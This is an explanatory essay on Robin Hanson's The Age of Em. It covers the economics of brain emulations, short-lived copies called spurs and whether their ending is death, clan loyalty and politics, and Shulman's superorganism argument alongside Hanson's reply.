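# Em social life in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em: spurs, clans and cities

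## What is an em, and why would most ems be poor copies of a few people?

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson forecasts how people would live if engineers could scan human brains and run them as software. The forecast applies only if brain emulation becomes cheap before anyone reaches human-level artificial intelligence (AI) by another route. He argues that emulations would then take over nearly all paid work, crowd into a few dense cities and earn barely enough to keep running.

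"Em" is Hanson's short form of "emulation". According to the *Introduction* to The Age of Em, engineers would make one by scanning a particular human brain, recording the features and connections of its cells, and building a computer model that processes signals in the same way. A good enough em would respond to what it sees and hears much as the original person would, so people could talk to it and persuade it to do a job. In a talk with the same title as the book, Hanson adds that somebody would have to convince a new em that it was an em, since its latest memory would be of being the human.

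Hanson compares making an em to moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer can work out how the program functions and rewrite it, or can write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one, then move the program across without understanding it. Emulating a brain requires cheap parallel computers, very fine scans, and a model of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. It doesn't require knowing how the brain as a whole thinks. Hanson leaves aside whether an em would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original.

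### Copying, speed and tweaks

An em is a computer file, so anyone with blank hardware and access to the file can make a copy. The copy starts with exactly the same memories, skills and habits as the original, and the two diverge as their experiences differ. A copy might last for centuries, or for an hour if somebody made it for one errand. Hanson calls such a short-lived copy a spur.

Ems can also run at different speeds. Brains do their work in parallel, so an em with more processors thinks faster. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, so an hour of experience costs about the same at any speed in that range. His typical em is a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed and would finish an eight-hour shift in 29 seconds.

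Hanson assumes that engineers could copy a human mind without understanding it well enough to redesign it. In the talk, he treats ems as black boxes. An operator can switch an em on or off, copy it, erase it, or change its speed, but cannot combine one person's musical ability with another person's memories. He does allow for small tweaks to an existing mind. *Book review: The Age of Em*, a 2016 post on the blog Bayesian Investor, interprets him as allowing enhancements that at most double an em's IQ before the gains tail off, and doubts that his reasons will persuade many skeptics. The limit on redesign matters because Hanson bases his predictions on what economists and psychologists know about humans, which he can apply to ems only if they keep human minds. If engineers could rebuild those minds freely, most of his predictions about family, loyalty and work would lose their basis.

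### From copying to subsistence wages

The wage argument applies ordinary supply and demand to workers whom employers can copy. An excellent programmer earns a lot today because many firms want her and there is only one of her. Running another copy of an em programmer costs hardware rent, energy, cooling and space, and as long as the job pays more than that, someone gains by making the copy. Each new copy competes with those already at work, so pay falls until the next copy would earn roughly what it costs to run.

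If only one person's copies were good, that person could stop wages from falling further by refusing to make more. Hanson thinks a small number of rivals would remove that power. By the time about 1,000 humans (about one in eight million people now alive) have become ems and compete for jobs, and about 1,000 useful tweaks exist, he expects almost all wages to be within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

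Governments could also stop wages from falling by limiting copies. Hanson grants that strong global coordination would work, but thinks it would require surveillance on a scale that is hard to manage. His prediction of low wages therefore depends on his assumption of competitive markets with little regulation, as well as on the technology.

Copying also explains why so few people would supply so many workers. The hardware for a mediocre accountant costs as much as the hardware for a superb one, and an employer can have as many copies of the superb one as it needs. Hanson therefore expects most ems to descend from the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs, and he calls all the copies of one human a clan. He puts the em population at many billions, perhaps trillions. The average clan among those thousand would have up to ten million members if there were ten billion ems, or up to a billion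 if there were a trillion. He ranks these ems with Olympic medalists and heads of state, but their talent earns them no premium because they compete with copies of equally talented people.

The Bayesian Investor review asks whether em wages would be 50 percent or 1 percent above subsistence, and complains that the difference matters. A comment under the review, apparently from Hanson, offers 10 percent as typical. That is consistent with "a factor of four" once working hours are counted. An em that works twelve hours of a 24-hour subjective day must earn in those twelve hours what the whole day costs to run. If it runs at the same speed all day, it breaks even when its hourly pay is twice its hourly running cost, and a 10 percent margin raises the ratio to 2.2.

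Hanson calls such wages Malthusian, after the economist who argued that population grows until most people can only just support themselves. He points out that most humans lived like this before industry, and nearly all animals always have. Peasants living this way went hungry because they could barely afford food. An em's main expense is the computation that runs its mind. A pleasant virtual room or dinner costs almost nothing by comparison, and the software need not include hunger, sickness or dirt. An em can therefore be poor and comfortable, but it has to keep working to pay for its hardware. The reviewer at Bayesian Investor suggests that it would be just as fair to call ems rich people with high living expenses.

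Em wages would be too low to keep a human alive, so humans would live off their investments. As a group they would get rich quickly, but Hanson warns in the talk that those who own little besides their ability to work would starve unless they had arranged insurance or some form of sharing beforehand.

### An economy that doubles every month

The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. Factories can turn out machines much faster than that, but extra machines do little good without extra workers, and workers take two decades to raise. Ems remove this bottleneck because factories can make them as fast as other equipment. The economy could then grow about as fast as factories can duplicate their own mass, which Hanson puts at a doubling every few weeks, or elsewhere every month or so.

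He also appeals to history. By his figures, the forager economy doubled every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 1,000 years, and the industrial economy every 15 years. Growth sped up by a factor of 250 the first time and about 67 the second. Another jump of either size would bring the doubling time to between three weeks and just under three months. His estimate falls within that range, but two jumps are weak evidence for a third, so it depends mainly on the argument from factories.

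The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), thought the book's craziest claim was that the economy would double every month. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, was more favorable. In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he judges the economic argument fairly robust regardless of the social details. He thinks it also applies to other kinds of AI, because they too would turn capital almost directly into labor.

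Hanson expects the era to last one or two calendar years. A kilo-em lives a thousand subjective years in each calendar year, so he says the era would seem to last for millennia. The economy would double about every month, which is 83 subjective years for a kilo-em, or about the length of its career before its mind grows too inflexible to compete. The typical em would see the economy double roughly once in its working life, so its world would feel steadier than ours. Two years of monthly doublings would multiply the economy about 17 million times. Hanson does not try to forecast what comes after the era.

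### Hanson's method and his confidence in it

Hanson assumes the technology exists, then asks what standard results in physics, engineering, economics, sociology and psychology imply. He chooses the option that seems most likely, or the simplest to analyze if several seem equally likely. He tries to fit the answers into a consistent scenario, and says he aims to describe what would happen, whether or not anyone would like it.

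Caplan complained that "the reasoning simply isn't very rigorous". Sandberg worries more generally that each detail added to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to come true as a whole. For example, if twenty independent predictions each have a 70 percent chance of coming true, the chance that they all do is less than one in a thousand.

Hanson agrees with that much. In a passage quoted in Sandberg's review, he puts the chance of his exact scenario at "much less than one in a thousand". His looser claim is that the analysis would usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent overall. Taken at face value, these figures imply that he gave the assumptions about a one in three chance of holding, if the analysis is useless when they fail.

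### The assumption about other AI

One of those assumptions was that other AI would be less than halfway to human level when ems arrived. Hanson had asked researchers with at least twenty years in the field how far their own specialty had come in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, reaching human level would take two to four centuries, and he expected ems within about a century. In a later post, *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he calculated that if ems arrived halfway through a three-century path to human-level AI, the economy would double ten more times before AI caught up. Those doublings would take ten months, which a typical em would experience as at least ten centuries.

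Events have turned out differently. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 458* that AI passed a bar exam in 2023, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and gold in 2025, and began to co-author new proofs. A reader commented under *Researcher Returns Diminish* that the post "has aged badly".

Brain emulation has also advanced, but it started far behind. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, but reports that nobody has yet recorded every spike of every neuron in any organism's brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses measures about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007 percent of the whole, according to the web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. Recent work on zebrafish larvae has cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron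 to roughly $100. At that price, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, guesses that a human emulation is a few decades away.

In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post written after the book, Hanson argues that ems don't need to beat other software at every task. Computers have been gaining on human workers partly because their hardware keeps improving while brains do not. Ems would run on the same hardware as other software, so they could win back tasks at which human-style minds are better. Even if ems earned only a tenth of world income, he thinks his scenario would describe their part of the economy. He also raises his unconditional estimate to 80 percent, from an original figure he gives as 5 percent.

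Jim Rutt put the opposite case to Hanson in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show. Humans can hold only about seven items in working memory and attend to one thing at a time, and software built from scratch need not share those limits. Rutt argued that if such software came first, there would be little point in making ems. The disagreement depends on whether brains remain the best design for some large class of jobs. Hanson's argument in his post depends on AI improving gradually across many separate tools, with no sudden arrival of one general system. The speed and breadth of recent progress have made that harder to defend.

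In an interview about ten years after the book came out, Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, Hanson still sees a "substantial chance" that ems will be the first human-level AI. That is hard to reconcile with the state of brain emulation and AI in late 2026. His more modest defense of the book is easier to accept. He argues that if the future deserves a hundred books, a scenario with a 1 percent chance deserves one of them.

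In the same interview, Hanson says he now fears that ems will take longer to arrive than he had hoped. This is mainly because he thinks modern societies have damaged the process by which cultures adapt, and has little to do with rival AI. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he expects an economic decline and a pause in innovation to begin in about forty years and last several centuries.

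## Why would an em make a copy that lasts an hour, and would the copy mind ending?

Hanson expects spurs to do most of the work in the em economy. Typically, a rested em looks over the day's jobs in the morning and copies itself onto spare hardware once for each job. Each of these spurs does its job, hands over the result, and then either ends or retires to a slow, cheap speed. The original goes on to the next day with no memory of the work. In one talk, Hanson describes an em that splits off copies to stand in line at the DMV, the American office that issues driving licenses.

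### What a spur saves

Hanson puts the saving from spurs at a factor of two or three, and a rough reconstruction gives about the same figure. Suppose an ordinary em works 12 hours a day, five days a week. It works 60 hours, but somebody has to pay to run it for all 168 hours of the week, so each hour of work takes 2.8 hours of running time. Slowing the em down at night wouldn't help, because an hour of experience costs about the same at any speed. A spur starts rested and ends before it needs to sleep, so it works for nearly its whole life. One night's sleep by the original can supply any number of spurs, so each spur's share of the cost of that sleep is trivial. If ordinary ems worked seven days a week, the saving would fall to a factor of two.

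The drawback of using a spur is that the original never learns what the spur learned. On the figures above, an hour of work that the em will remember takes 1.8 hours more running time than an hour of a spur's work, so it makes sense only if what the em learns is worth at least that much extra time. A trainee surgeon should probably keep her memories of an operation, but she doesn't need to remember a trip to the DMV.

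A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, wondered whether ems might merge the valuable parts of a spur's experience back into the original. Hanson's main scenario rules out that kind of editing, but the spur can still leave notes.

### Why an hour?

Hanson expects short tasks because workers tire. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Age of Em* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), he draws on research on human workers to say that mental performance falls by about 0.1 percent for each minute of work and recovers by about 1 percent for each minute of rest. An hour of work therefore lowers performance by about 6 percent, and six minutes of rest restore it. He concludes that people need a break every hour or two, and that many em tasks would last about an hour to match. A spur that finishes within the hour can skip the break because it ends instead of resting.

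A simple model built on the same figures gives a similar answer. If performance falls in a straight line, a spur that works for an hour without a break averages 97 percent of its best, while one that works for eight hours averages 76 percent. Very short spurs are also wasteful, because somebody has to brief each one and read its report. A spur that works for T minutes does as much work as a fresh em would in T − 0.0005T² minutes, and uses T + b minutes of running time, where b is the overhead. If the overhead is two minutes, a spur does the most work per minute of running time when it lasts 61 minutes. With ten minutes of overhead, the best length is a little over two hours.

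Alexander reasons that an employer could let a surgeon sleep for one full night, save a copy of her, and start that copy at the beginning of every shift. When the surgeon gets tired, she finishes her current operation, and the employer deletes her and starts the rested copy again, so she never needs a second night's sleep.

Hanson also describes an em that goes on holiday every day. Each morning it makes a thousand copies, which work for 24 hours before the employer deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant holiday and starts work in a good mood, yet 99.9 percent of the ems running at any moment are at work. By Hanson's figures, an em that took no breaks would fall to zero performance in under 17 hours, so the 24-hour shift is too long, but the arrangement would work just as well with shorter-lived copies.

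Hanson tells a similar story about a plumber in *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, a 2017 TED talk. The plumber remembers working only two hours a day for 20 years, but each day a thousand copies of him did a two-hour job and only one went on to the next day. Hanson says the plumber is really working "well over 99 percent of the time". Counting the survivor's other 22 hours, the figure is 98.9 percent, or 99.3 percent if eight hours of sleep are left out, so nearly all of the plumber's time is still spent working.

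When a questioner at the other talk compared this to *The Truman Show*, Hanson replied that the plumber would be fooling himself and would know the truth if anyone asked. He thinks people today fool themselves in a similar way to feel all right about going to work.

### Keeping secrets

A spur's memories are lost when it ends, so ems could trust spurs with private information. Hanson mentions counseling, auditing and law enforcement as examples. A police spur could read someone's private files and report only the crimes it found.

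Hanson also describes using spurs in a "safe", which is a sealed computer. Suppose a president wants to invade another country but says the reasons are secret. A citizen and the president each put a spur in the safe. The president's spur explains the reasons, and the citizen's spur decides whether they are convincing. The citizen's spur then sends out a yes or no, and nothing else ever leaves the safe. The citizen has good reason to believe the answer because the spur had the same memories and judgment as the citizen when it was made, shortly before.

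The president's spur could still bring forged evidence, which the citizen's spur would struggle to check from inside the safe, and both sides have to trust whoever built it. One bit reveals very little, but repeated use would reveal more, since 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item in a million. The citizen's spur also has to accept that it will never come out, because a spur desperate to survive might give whichever answer it thought would keep it running.

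### Retiring slowly

A spur doesn't have to end when its job does. It can retire to a slower speed, and running at 1 percent of its working speed costs 1 percent as much. In Alexander's example, a year at normal speed costs $100 and an em has saved $10. It can rent a thousandth of the computer for 10 cents a year and run at a thousandth of normal speed. If it puts its $10 in a bond that pays 1 percent a year, the interest covers the rent. The em can then run for as long as the bond keeps paying, though it will experience only about one week every 20 years.

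Slowing down helps only because it lets the savings earn interest between one subjective hour and the next. A spur that earned 10 percent more than its costs during an hour's work could buy only six more minutes if it spent the money at once. Alexander also suggests that thousands of copies could pool their savings and let one, chosen at random, retire on the total while the others end.

The main danger for slow retirees is that something goes wrong in the world around them. If the em era lasts two years, an em running at a thousandth of human speed will experience less than 18 hours of it. Hanson adds that retirement homes might not care for their residents as promised, and that an em's friends might not notice. He compares slow retirees to the ghosts of literature, who are all around us but know little, change little and are obsessed with the past. In virtual spaces, other ems wouldn't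 see retirees or spurs unless they asked to.

### The forgotten party

Hanson predicts that ems would not think of a spur's ending as death. They would think of the spur as a part of themselves that they chose not to remember. He explains this with an analogy that he uses in his talks and in a blog post called *Is Forgotten Party Death?*

Suppose you take a drug at the start of a party that will stop you from remembering it. Late in the evening, you could think that you are about to die, because the person who wakes up tomorrow will know nothing about tonight. Or you could think that you will go on tomorrow and just won't remember this. A spur near the end of its task has the same two options. Hanson expects ems to take the second, more relaxed view, "not because it's philosophically correct", but because it helps them get along.

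In the blog post he goes further and argues that the two cases really are alike. According to a reply on the blog Nintil (2016), he does this with an intermediate case, in which a person goes to a distant place, does something there and forgets it. We can also describe this as an em going into storage while its spur works and then ends. If both descriptions fit, whatever we say about the partygoer must also apply to the spur.

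Nintil rejects the hybrid, arguing that the first description involves one person throughout, while the second involves two, one of whom stops existing. It ties personal identity to the physical brain in which a person's experiences happen, and that brain stays fairly constant over time. On this view, the partygoer survives and the spur dies.

This works better for humans than for ems. Ems can move between computers, so if changing hardware were death, they would die every time they moved. The obvious way to make an em forget a party would be to save its file beforehand and reload it afterwards, which is the same as putting the original in storage, running a spur and ending it. Hanson's hybrid therefore seems to succeed for ems whose originals are in storage. It is less convincing for the usual spur, whose original is awake somewhere else.

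A reader on Overcoming Bias noticed the same equivalence and used it to argue against Hanson. For the analogy to work, the drug has to restore the brain exactly to its earlier state. If it took effect while you were halfway through a sentence, you would finish that sentence again when it wore off. Alcohol doesn't reset the brain like this. People who black out at a party wake up with the same brain that was at the party, along with a hangover and perhaps a grudge they can't explain. Most of us are relaxed about forgetting a party this way, but we might feel differently about a drug that reset us.

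### The last minute

If you were the spur at minute 59, you would remember this morning as your own. You would also know that someone else has your childhood, your marriage and your plans, and will still have them tomorrow. You could call that person, which the partygoer can't do with tomorrow's self, and learn that they know nothing about your last hour. The partygoer expects to fall asleep and wake up with a gap in their memory, but it is much less clear what you should expect.

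Thinking Complete's *My attitude towards death* (2022) distinguishes two reasons for wanting to avoid death, fearing death and loving life. A spur that loves life has little reason to mind ending, because almost everything it cares about will continue without it. A spur that fears its own experience stopping may not be comforted by knowing that somebody very similar will be fine. But *My attitude towards death* also notes that some people seem to have lost a long-term fear of death by changing their idea of personal identity, through meditation, drugs or philosophical argument. Ems would have a stronger practical reason to try this.

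Ronald Bailey doubts that spurs would accept ending. In Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he quotes Hanson's line that "when life is cheap, death can be cheap as well" and objects that every spur would be a fully aware person with its own identity, which he sees as a huge potential source of conflict. He also admits that rebels would get nowhere, because their originals would give them only enough energy and computing time for the task. That makes an uprising less likely, but it doesn't support Hanson's claim about how spurs would feel, since a spur might end quietly only because it can't resist.

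### Is a surviving copy enough?

In the classic discussion, *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a machine that scans him and builds a replica on Mars, but damages his heart and leaves him on Earth with a few days to live. He argues that dying while the replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival, because he cares that someone will carry on his memories, intentions and character, whether or not that person is strictly him.

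Parfit had an experience like the forgotten party when he took sleeping pills that erased his memory of the time just before he fell asleep. He wrote that his relation during that time to himself the next day was in some ways like a relation to another person. If he solved a problem then, he would have to leave himself a letter with the solution.

Parfit thought the length of the separation mattered. A man whose replica had lived its own life for forty years would get much less comfort from it than a man whose replica had split off ten minutes or ten days ago. If Parfit is right, a spur loses very little by ending after an hour, but a copy that has spent years on its own project loses a great deal. This supports Hanson's view of spurs better than the party analogy does, because it doesn't require the spur to believe that it will wake up tomorrow.

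The essay *Killed by Bad Philosophy* argues that the unique wiring of a brain is the seat of the self, so a person could survive death by having their brain preserved and uploaded. This view is less helpful for spurs than for the step from human to em, because after an hour a spur's wiring differs slightly from the original's, and ending the spur destroys that difference. During Caplan and Hanson's 2009 argument about copies and identity, a commenter on Econlib suggested dropping the question of identity and asking whether a person's "characteristic data is worth saving". By that standard, the loss is whatever the spur learned in its hour.

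For beings who can move, pause and reload themselves, Parfit's view seems easier to live by than one that ties a person to a particular piece of hardware. But someone who thinks that every separate stream of experience counts can still consistently say that each spur dies, and the number of deaths would then be appalling. An hour for a kilo-em lasts 3.6 seconds of ordinary time, so a workforce of a billion such spurs, constantly replaced, would mean 24 trillion deaths a day.

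### Does the forecast need an answer?

Alexander thinks whether a spur's ending counts as death is "almost irrelevant" to what would happen, because at least some ems will believe it doesn't, and they will volunteer to make spurs and get the work. Even Nintil accepts this part of the argument. If Robin Hanson were the only person who held these views, the em world would fill with copies of him.

How well this works depends on how rare the attitude is. If one person in ten could be a calm spur, employers could choose the best thousand from about 800 million people and would lose little talent. If only one in 10,000 could, employers would be choosing from 800,000. If calmness is unrelated to talent, they would then have to accept one candidate in 800, and Hanson could no longer compare the typical em to an Olympic medalist.

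Selection also acts on what spurs do, whatever they believe. A reader on Overcoming Bias pointed out that selection might just as easily favor a willingness to die, as it has in honeybees and ants. An employer needs a spur to finish its work and end without trouble, and a spur that thinks it is dying for a good cause would do that as reliably as one that thinks it is forgetting a party. Hanson therefore has good grounds for predicting that most spurs would cooperate, but weaker grounds for predicting what they would believe about ending.

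How employers would treat spurs depends partly on whether spurs see ending as forgetting or as a death to fear. In a 2016 exchange on Econlib, Caplan asked why the creators of ems wouldn't threaten them with sudden death to make them work harder. If ems saw ending as forgetting, that threat would have little effect on a spur that expected to end within the hour anyway. It would work much better on spurs that were willing to die but still afraid of it.

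Another reader on Hanson's blog couldn't see why any em would choose to end when it could go on living. One answer is that the em would have to pay for the extra time, and on subsistence wages it would soon need another job. If too many good workers still refused, employers could offer slow retirement, or could store the spur's file instead of deleting it. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save a copy of themselves every five subjective minutes, so storing one more file per spur should not cost much.

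## What would hold a clan of copies together?

A clan could last as long as the em economy, even though a spur may last only an hour. Hanson expects about a thousand clans to earn most of the wages, and each of them to go by a single name, such as "John". These clans would know one another very well and would discriminate against ems from rarer clans.

The figure of 1,000 clans is rough. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, suggested about 300 originals, and he told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that most ems would descend from "a few hundred humans". With so few clans, em life might somewhat resemble life in a forager band, where everyone knew everyone. If a copy of George walks into a meeting, you may never have met that copy, but you know George's history, personality and tastes. A thousand clans make only about 500,000 possible pairs, so in a population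 of many billions, almost any two clans would have dealt with each other many times.

### Why trust a copy?

Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people today trust their families, or even their identical twins. Unlike twins, who share their genes but grow up as two people, two copies who split last year remember the same childhood, first job and private embarrassments, so each can make a good guess at what the other would do with a loan or a secret.

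An em can know its copies well and still be unable to rely on them, since a selfish em has excellent reason to think its copies are selfish too. The law would help, because clans in The Age of Em are legally liable for what their members do. Without this liability, a spur could commit fraud in the afternoon and end by evening, leaving nobody to punish. If the other Johns have to pay, they have a reason to keep every John honest, and outsiders have a reason to trust a John they have never met.

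A commenter on Overcoming Bias asked whether a clan is more like a person or a family. Another had pictured a clan as one person doing many things at once, but agreed that it is more like a family if copies can't share new memories.

### What the clan does

Hanson expects clans to pool money, negotiate with employers, buy goods for their members and act together in politics. A clan could also buy a stake in a firm where many of its members work. A member who cheated the firm's evaluation system would then cost other members money, so Hanson expects employees to concentrate more on being useful. Clans would also pay for young ems to do impressive things, so that many older copies could brag about them later.

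The clan would also give advice, perhaps through a voice in the em's head, based on what happened to millions of similar copies. In Alexander's invented example, an Elon Musk who wants to ask out a Taylor Swift looks up the record and finds that Swifts say yes to Musks 87.35 percent of the time. A clan with millions of members could easily supply the 4,200 or so earlier attempts needed to estimate that rate to within one percentage point. It would have more trouble judging whether those earlier couples were enough like this one. Hanson thinks teams would develop their own cultures, which would make advice from copies in other teams less useful.

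### Keeping copies apart

Hanson says he has "really struggled with" how ems would feel about their own copies, because no current relationship is much like the one between copies. In an interview with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he compares copies with the past and future selves of one person. We readily accept that the person who woke up in our bed ten years ago was us, but we might find it harder to feel that way about a copy who is alive now and has a better job.

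He therefore expects clans to discourage their members from arguing or competing, and perhaps even to stop them from watching one another. An em would hear the clan's advice without seeing the other members. Hanson compares this to living in a house that looks exactly like 20 others, which you might not mind if the others were somewhere else.

Clans also have a financial reason to avoid rivalry. If two equally good Johns spend a week competing for a job, the clan earns one wage whoever wins and loses the time they both spent. But the members still have to decide who gets the job. Hanson thinks competition would favor personalities that are good at governing copies of themselves. Some clans might also use decision markets, in which people bet on what would happen under each option.

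### Favoritism, coalitions and votes

The trust that holds a clan together could also damage the firms and cities where its members work. In *Beware Extended Family*, Hanson says clans in most farming societies organized production, marriage, law and insurance. People trusted their own clan and felt little obligation to treat outsiders fairly. He thinks industry made us rich partly by weakening these ties, because firms, cities and nations need people to deal fairly with strangers.

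Em clans would be far bigger than human families, and Hanson expects their nepotism to cause more trouble. A manager from the John clan might find dozens of other Johns among the applicants for a job, while a human manager rarely finds a cousin. Expert advice would suffer too. If ten clans supplied all the experts in a field in equal numbers, a randomly chosen panel of three reviewing a John's work would have a 27 percent chance of including another John. Even an honest John on the panel would tend to share the expert's blind spots. Hanson expects ems to need strong rules against nepotism, and to rely less on experts whose advice is hard to check.

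In politics, Hanson worries that coalitions of clans would keep changing. Suppose three clans, John, Ana and Raj, divide a budget of 100 by majority vote. John and Ana agree to take 50 each. Raj, who would get nothing, offers Ana 60 and keeps 40. John can then offer Raj 50 to switch, and so on. Whatever the division, two of the clans can gain by cutting out the third. Hanson thinks this kind of politics could dominate em firms and cities, with high costs from lobbying and repeated changes of policy.

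Giving each em one vote would make things worse, because a clan could win elections by making more ems. The money that runs one kilo-em would run a million ems at a thousandth of human speed, and they would have a million votes to the kilo-em's one. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed, which would give both sides the same total. A clan could still buy votes by buying more computing power, but it would gain nothing by dividing that power among more ems. The weighting would require intrusive monitoring of every em's speed. It would probably also have to use average speed over a long period, or clans could rent extra hardware for election day.

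### The team comes first

Hanson expects ems to care more from day to day about their job and their team than about their clan. They can take their clan for granted, so they put more effort into being good team members.

Teams would also keep friends together. Suppose employers want ten copies of Ana but only three of her best friend, Bob. Seven Anas would lose their best friend. In his 2012 talk, Hanson proposes copying whole teams of perhaps a hundred or a thousand ems, with most of their friends and lovers inside the team. The members would later end or retire together, so nobody would outlive their friends. He thinks having two copies of the same person on a team would be a bit weird, so a typical team would draw each member from a different clan. According to Reason's review of the book, employers would copy especially successful teams as often as needed.

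This works best for jobs that employ huge numbers of similar workers. Hanson expects those teams to socialize mostly among themselves and almost never break up. In more specialized jobs, colleagues would coordinate less on when they start and retire. Team members might also let one another read the surface of their minds, while using software to hide their feelings from outsiders. If a member became depressed or lovesick, the others might bring back a version of that member from before the trouble began.

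While writing the book, Hanson asked his blog readers to imagine how copied teams would feel about one another. In *Help Me Imagine*, you belong to a close community of fifty to a few hundred people that runs a cleaning or repair business. Five years ago, somebody made a hundred copies of it, including all its marriages and friendships. You could ignore the other copies, or ask how many copies of your marriage had survived and what the fights were about. You might choose the same films and dinners as the other groups to make their experience more relevant to yours.

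Knowing how other copies get along could change how ems treat each other. If you stay late at a party, your husband may not mind until he learns that most of his copies are angry with most of yours. His quarrel with you then becomes partly a quarrel between two groups. Hanson expects ems to make their working relationships more alike, so that they can learn from one another, but to keep their friendships more distinct as a sign of loyalty.

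A newly copied team would start to diverge at once. Hanson calls copying an identity-defining event and expects each new team to create its own culture quickly. He leaves open whether ems who drifted apart would lose their sense of being the same person gradually or in steps. If identity fades gradually, there is no obvious point at which a distant John should stop being liable for another John's crimes. If it changes in steps, each major copying event could create a subclan with its own money and loyalties.

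### Friends and lovers

Hanson expects most ems to want romance and lasting partners, even though they don't need sex to reproduce and employers might prefer workers with less interest in it. Ems would usually invite only one member of a clan to any social occasion, so nobody would be confused about which copy they loved. Older copies of both partners might arrange a marriage, knowing how earlier matches between their copies had worked. But Fitch points out that if one couple divorced, all their copies might get nervous, which could contribute to more divorces.

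If employers wanted twice as much work from women as from men, the men could run at half speed. Men and women could still pair off one to one, and each husband would speed up to spend time with his wife. Hanson also considers whether the imbalance might encourage asexuality, homosexuality or changes of gender.

Some ems would be open source, meaning anyone could copy and run them, including as lovers. Alexander quotes Hanson's estimate that a minute with an equal partner should be worth at least about half as much as a minute with the best open-source lover. One possible reason is that you would pay to run both yourself and the open-source lover, while an equal partner would pay to run themselves. Children would be rare, since one child could grow up and be copied into millions of workers. They would often be like celebrities, because so many later copies would remember or study their lives.

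### Shulman's superorganisms

Hanson's clans cooperate, but their members still have their own interests. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would push related ems to cooperate much more, forming "superorganisms" whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

He starts with the gains from deleting copies freely. He thinks a group might multiply its output severalfold on tasks of less than about an hour by using spurs of an em saved at its most productive moment. The group could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best students as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could test changes to the brain software in the same way, although most changes would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. Self-interested ems would try to escape such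 treatment, but members of a superorganism would consent to it.

The group would make sure copies were loyal by testing them exhaustively, putting them in staged situations and inspecting their software. It would then save a version that passed. Experience might change a copy's values, so after a short time the group would delete it and start another from the saved version. Every new copy would begin with the same loyalties, however many the group made.

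Shulman thinks some people already have suitable attitudes. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine like Parfit's destroys the original and leaves a replica. He admits that this question concerned a single successor, not dying for a copy who is already alive. But a soldier who would die for her country might do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life. He also argues that selfish ems would want loyal descendants. If Ana cares equally about two future copies of herself, she would want them to care about each other and would have reason to train them to do so.

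Competition would then favor superorganisms. If ordinary ems earn 10 percent more than they cost to run, a superorganism that does the same work for 15 percent less could keep the same margin and still push wages below what ordinary ems cost to run. A country could ban superorganisms, but in an economy that doubles in weeks, a rival that allowed them might soon be much stronger.

War makes the difference clearer. If a first strike would destroy the enemy completely but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population, self-interested ems would see that as a disaster. Shulman thinks a superorganism would see it as no worse than the deletions it carries out every day. If it could still double its numbers every month, it would replace the losses in a little over three months, though retaliation would presumably destroy many of the factories too.

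Shulman thinks superorganisms might eventually form a world government. They could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force with copies that never changed their minds, and groups that distrusted each other could enforce treaties with joint inspection teams. These arrangements could prevent a ruinous race to alter minds for profit, or they could create a permanent dictatorship.

Shulman gives arguments for the economic gains and the competitive pressure, but he mostly assumes that the tests would catch disloyal ems and that the ems most willing to be deleted would be good enough workers. He also assumes that loyalty is the way to get these gains, which Hanson disputes.

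### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson answers that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains more cheaply. Farmers whose land didn't produce enough have long faced starvation, and more efficient farmers replaced them without needing their devotion. Ems could go further by agreeing to the terms of a copy's life before making it. The copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to run. This would favor people who accept such deals peacefully, which is a much weaker requirement than loyalty to a superorganism. Ems would need property rights anyway to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, so Hanson thinks applying the same rules within a clan would add little cost.

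This is a good answer on deletion, because whoever controls the hardware can stop running an em whether or not it is loyal. It assumes that courts work and that copies don't band together to break their agreements. It is less convincing for jobs that depend on trust, because a contract that ends a guard on time doesn't make him honest during his shift.

Hanson also thinks resetting copies would slow innovation. Copies that have learned different jobs may be hard to merge, and a single em that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. A clan could save a master copy for each job, but the masters would have different experiences, and the clan would have to check that they still shared its values.

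Hanson doubts more generally that anyone could keep values the same across a very large group. He reads Shulman as treating values like a small file that is easy to copy, and replies that they may be hard to separate from the rest of the mind. Restoring a whole saved em avoids that difficulty but erases whatever the em has learned since it was saved. Hanson points out that teams and firms share values more closely than nations do, and that evolution has already made humans good at loyalty in small groups. More loyalty might therefore require giving up something else, such as mental agility. These are arguments by analogy from humans, who couldn't be copied or reset, and Hanson assumes that they also apply to ems.

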